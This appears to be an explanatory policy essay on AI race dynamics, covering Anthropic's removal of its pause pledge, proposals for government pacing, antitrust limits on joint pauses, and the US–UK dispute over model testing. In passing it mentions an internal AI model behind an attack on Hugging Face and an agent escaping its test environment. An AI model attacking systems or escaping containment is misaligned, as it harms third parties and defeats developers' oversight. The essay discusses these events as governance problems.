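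The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on six subjects, including risk assessment and governance, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Anthropic came first with a C+. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The index covers much more than whether companies kept their promises, so its grades are not comparable with the 2025 percentages. But the finding about pauses is relevant here because competition should put the most pressure on that kind of promise.

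In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies on 65 criteria. They found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell what a company would do in a given situation or whether it had kept its word. Rivals get little assurance from such commitments because they cannot tell when a company has broken one.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

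Anthropic made one of the clearest promises of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. It pledged to pause development of more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and removed that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

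In terms of the game, Anthropic had promised to run the test whatever its rival did, which could leave it with 15 while the rival earned 145. It replaced that promise with a policy that depends on its rivals' position, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

The change has a reasonable defence. A company that stops alone may lose the money and staff it needs for safety research, and its influence over the rest of the industry. If Anthropic would not have kept the old promise under pressure, the new policy is more honest, and officials who were relying on the promise now know they need something else to rely on.

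But a close race, when a pause would be most useful, is also when any company is least likely to have the significant lead that the new condition requires. If every developer adopted the same policy, they could all continue with weak safeguards and cite one another as the reason. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

The change may have affected other companies too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, observes that developers can revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally, and argues that when one weakens its standards, the others face market pressure to follow. The finding that four leading developers had all weakened their pledges fits this argument, but doesn't show that any of them copied another.

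Companies under competitive pressure sometimes hold back. The Straits Times reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to only a handful of trusted organisations because criminals could have used it to find security flaws. This restraint probably benefited the public a good deal, but it was easier than pausing development because Anthropic could keep improving the model while limiting who used it.

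### Asking the government to set the pace

If competition stops companies from slowing down alone, one solution is for the government to slow them all down together. In a July 2026 letter, employees of AI companies asked for government help with this problem. Dario Amodei made a similar case that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he called for embedded evaluators, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries.

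These proposals require very different things of rivals. Anthropic could admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but it could not slow the industry down alone. A government could slow the industry by penalising companies that went too fast, or by checking that each company had complied and assuring the others that it had. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, which suggests at least two leading developers might prefer the outcome in which everyone runs the test.

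President Trump rejected calls for coordinated regulation and dismissed worldwide AI rules as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

One good argument against coordinated pacing is that the companies asking for it are already ahead, and slower development would help them stay there. A limit on the pace of development would hurt a newcomer that must improve quickly to survive much more than it would hurt OpenAI. This is a strong reason not to let leading developers write the limit.

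Foreign competition is another difficulty. If American companies stopped for six months and Chinese companies did not, the Chinese companies would take business from them, and China would gain any military advantage. The best American models still had a clear lead over the Chinese model Kimi K3 in a simulated attack that British and American testers ran in July 2026. That lead suggests some room for caution, but one hacking test is not enough to tell how many months a country can safely wait.

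Delay also harms the public, because officials who slowed down every model would hold back defenders, such as the hospitals in the earlier example, as well as attackers.

It is unclear what the government would measure. If it limited releases, companies could keep training more powerful models internally, and an internal model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Enforcing a limit on training would require inspectors who could see how much computing power each company used and for what purpose. Officials would also need published criteria to avoid another dispute like the one over Fable 5.

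For these reasons, a narrow rule seems easier to defend than a general limit on the pace of AI development. For example, the government could require any developer whose agent gets out of its test environment to stop that training run and show inspectors a working fix before restarting. This would keep developers from gaining an advantage by continuing after an escape, and officials would not have to decide how fast AI as a whole should advance.

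### What competitors may legally agree

American companies that wanted to coordinate a pause without a new law would have to consider antitrust law, which protects competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

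Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a joint pause is one of the hard cases. Suppose five developers agree to stop work on a type of model until they have better safeguards. They may be trying to prevent a disaster, but they are also agreeing to produce less, which a court could see as a classic restriction of output. A company that pauses on its own makes no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply.

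OpenAI's charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could make the decision to stop competing unilaterally, but assisting the other project would require its consent, and the two companies might then have an agreement not to compete.

| What developers might agree to do | Likely legal position in the United States |
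|---|---|
| Warn each other about cyberattacks and security flaws | The 2015 law on sharing such information exempts this from antitrust law, if Congress has renewed it |
| Test each other's models or do safety research together | Usually the rule of reason; OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 |
| Write a common testing standard | Usually the rule of reason, with more risk if the standard shuts out smaller rivals |
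| Pause development together | A serious risk, because it restricts output |
| Fix prices or divide up customers | Automatically illegal |

Uncertainty about antitrust law can be enough to deter companies from working together. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their joint tests to public models because working on unreleased ones would have attracted more scrutiny. Federal agencies used to publish guidelines on which collaborations were likely to be legal under antitrust law, but withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the Federal Trade Commission, voted against withdrawing them.

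An existing law on joint research guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying projects and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a pause. Felstead wants Congress to add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review. Without these conditions, companies could call any convenient delay a safety measure.

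Having government officials in the room makes a federal lawsuit less likely, especially when one of them is the chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Officials can also stop the discussion if it turns to prices or launch dates. But informal encouragement does not give companies legal immunity, even if the government organised the meeting. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their joint buying programme and gone along with it, but the Supreme Court held that this did not protect them. State governments and customers can also sue, whatever federal officials think of an agreement.

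The government has safer ways to help. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a "business review", which states whether the department currently expects to challenge their plan, but others can still sue. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a formal voluntary agreement that gives companies a legal defence if they follow its terms. Officials used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Congress could also let an agency order each developer to pause, so that the companies would be obeying the law separately instead of making a deal with each other.

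Competitors may also lobby together for such a law, because courts generally protect joint requests to government. Amodei and Altman can therefore ask Congress to slow their whole industry with much less legal risk than if they agreed between themselves to slow down.

### Washington, London and the order of testing

Governments also compete, and two of them can make conflicting demands on a developer. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

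Koopman (2026) reported in City AM the next day, in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK safety*, that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The American official said Washington wanted to make sure the models were secure before companies shared them with allies, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK AI Security Institute. The company said it had initially limited access to American organisations and was working with the US government to include international partners as soon as possible.

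Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had acknowledged earlier in September that the institute had not received the model. He said that it kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers" and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. This does not necessarily contradict the American official, since officials in Washington may have tested Astra first. In a public reply quoted by Business Standard, the British government avoided a quarrel, saying that the institute "continues to work closely with the US government" and that no country can deal with these risks alone.

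The US government had a plausible security argument, because every extra organisation with access to an unreleased model is another place from which someone could steal or misuse it. But testing in sequence takes longer. If American officials used their full 30 days and the British then needed two weeks, a developer would wait 44 days, compared with 30 if both tested at the same time. A developer with a rival close behind might well drop the British test, since it is voluntary.

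The United States would also lose out if the British institute saw a model only after release, because the US government and the developer would lose a second opinion while there was still time to fix problems. The institute is better funded than CAISI and has found vulnerabilities in both companies' models.

The restriction did not last long. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had reversed its request. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, also citing the Telegraph, says the change followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

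The episode exposes a weakness in the British arrangement that has little to do with developers' trust in the institute. Anthropic could have valued the relationship and still put its own government first, because the Commerce Department had cut off foreign access to two of its models in June. A British law requiring developers to submit their models, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights has proposed, would give the institute a firmer claim to them. But it could also leave an American company unable to meet both its legal duty in Britain and a request from the US government. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing in writing that their testers will start at the same time, under security rules that both accept.
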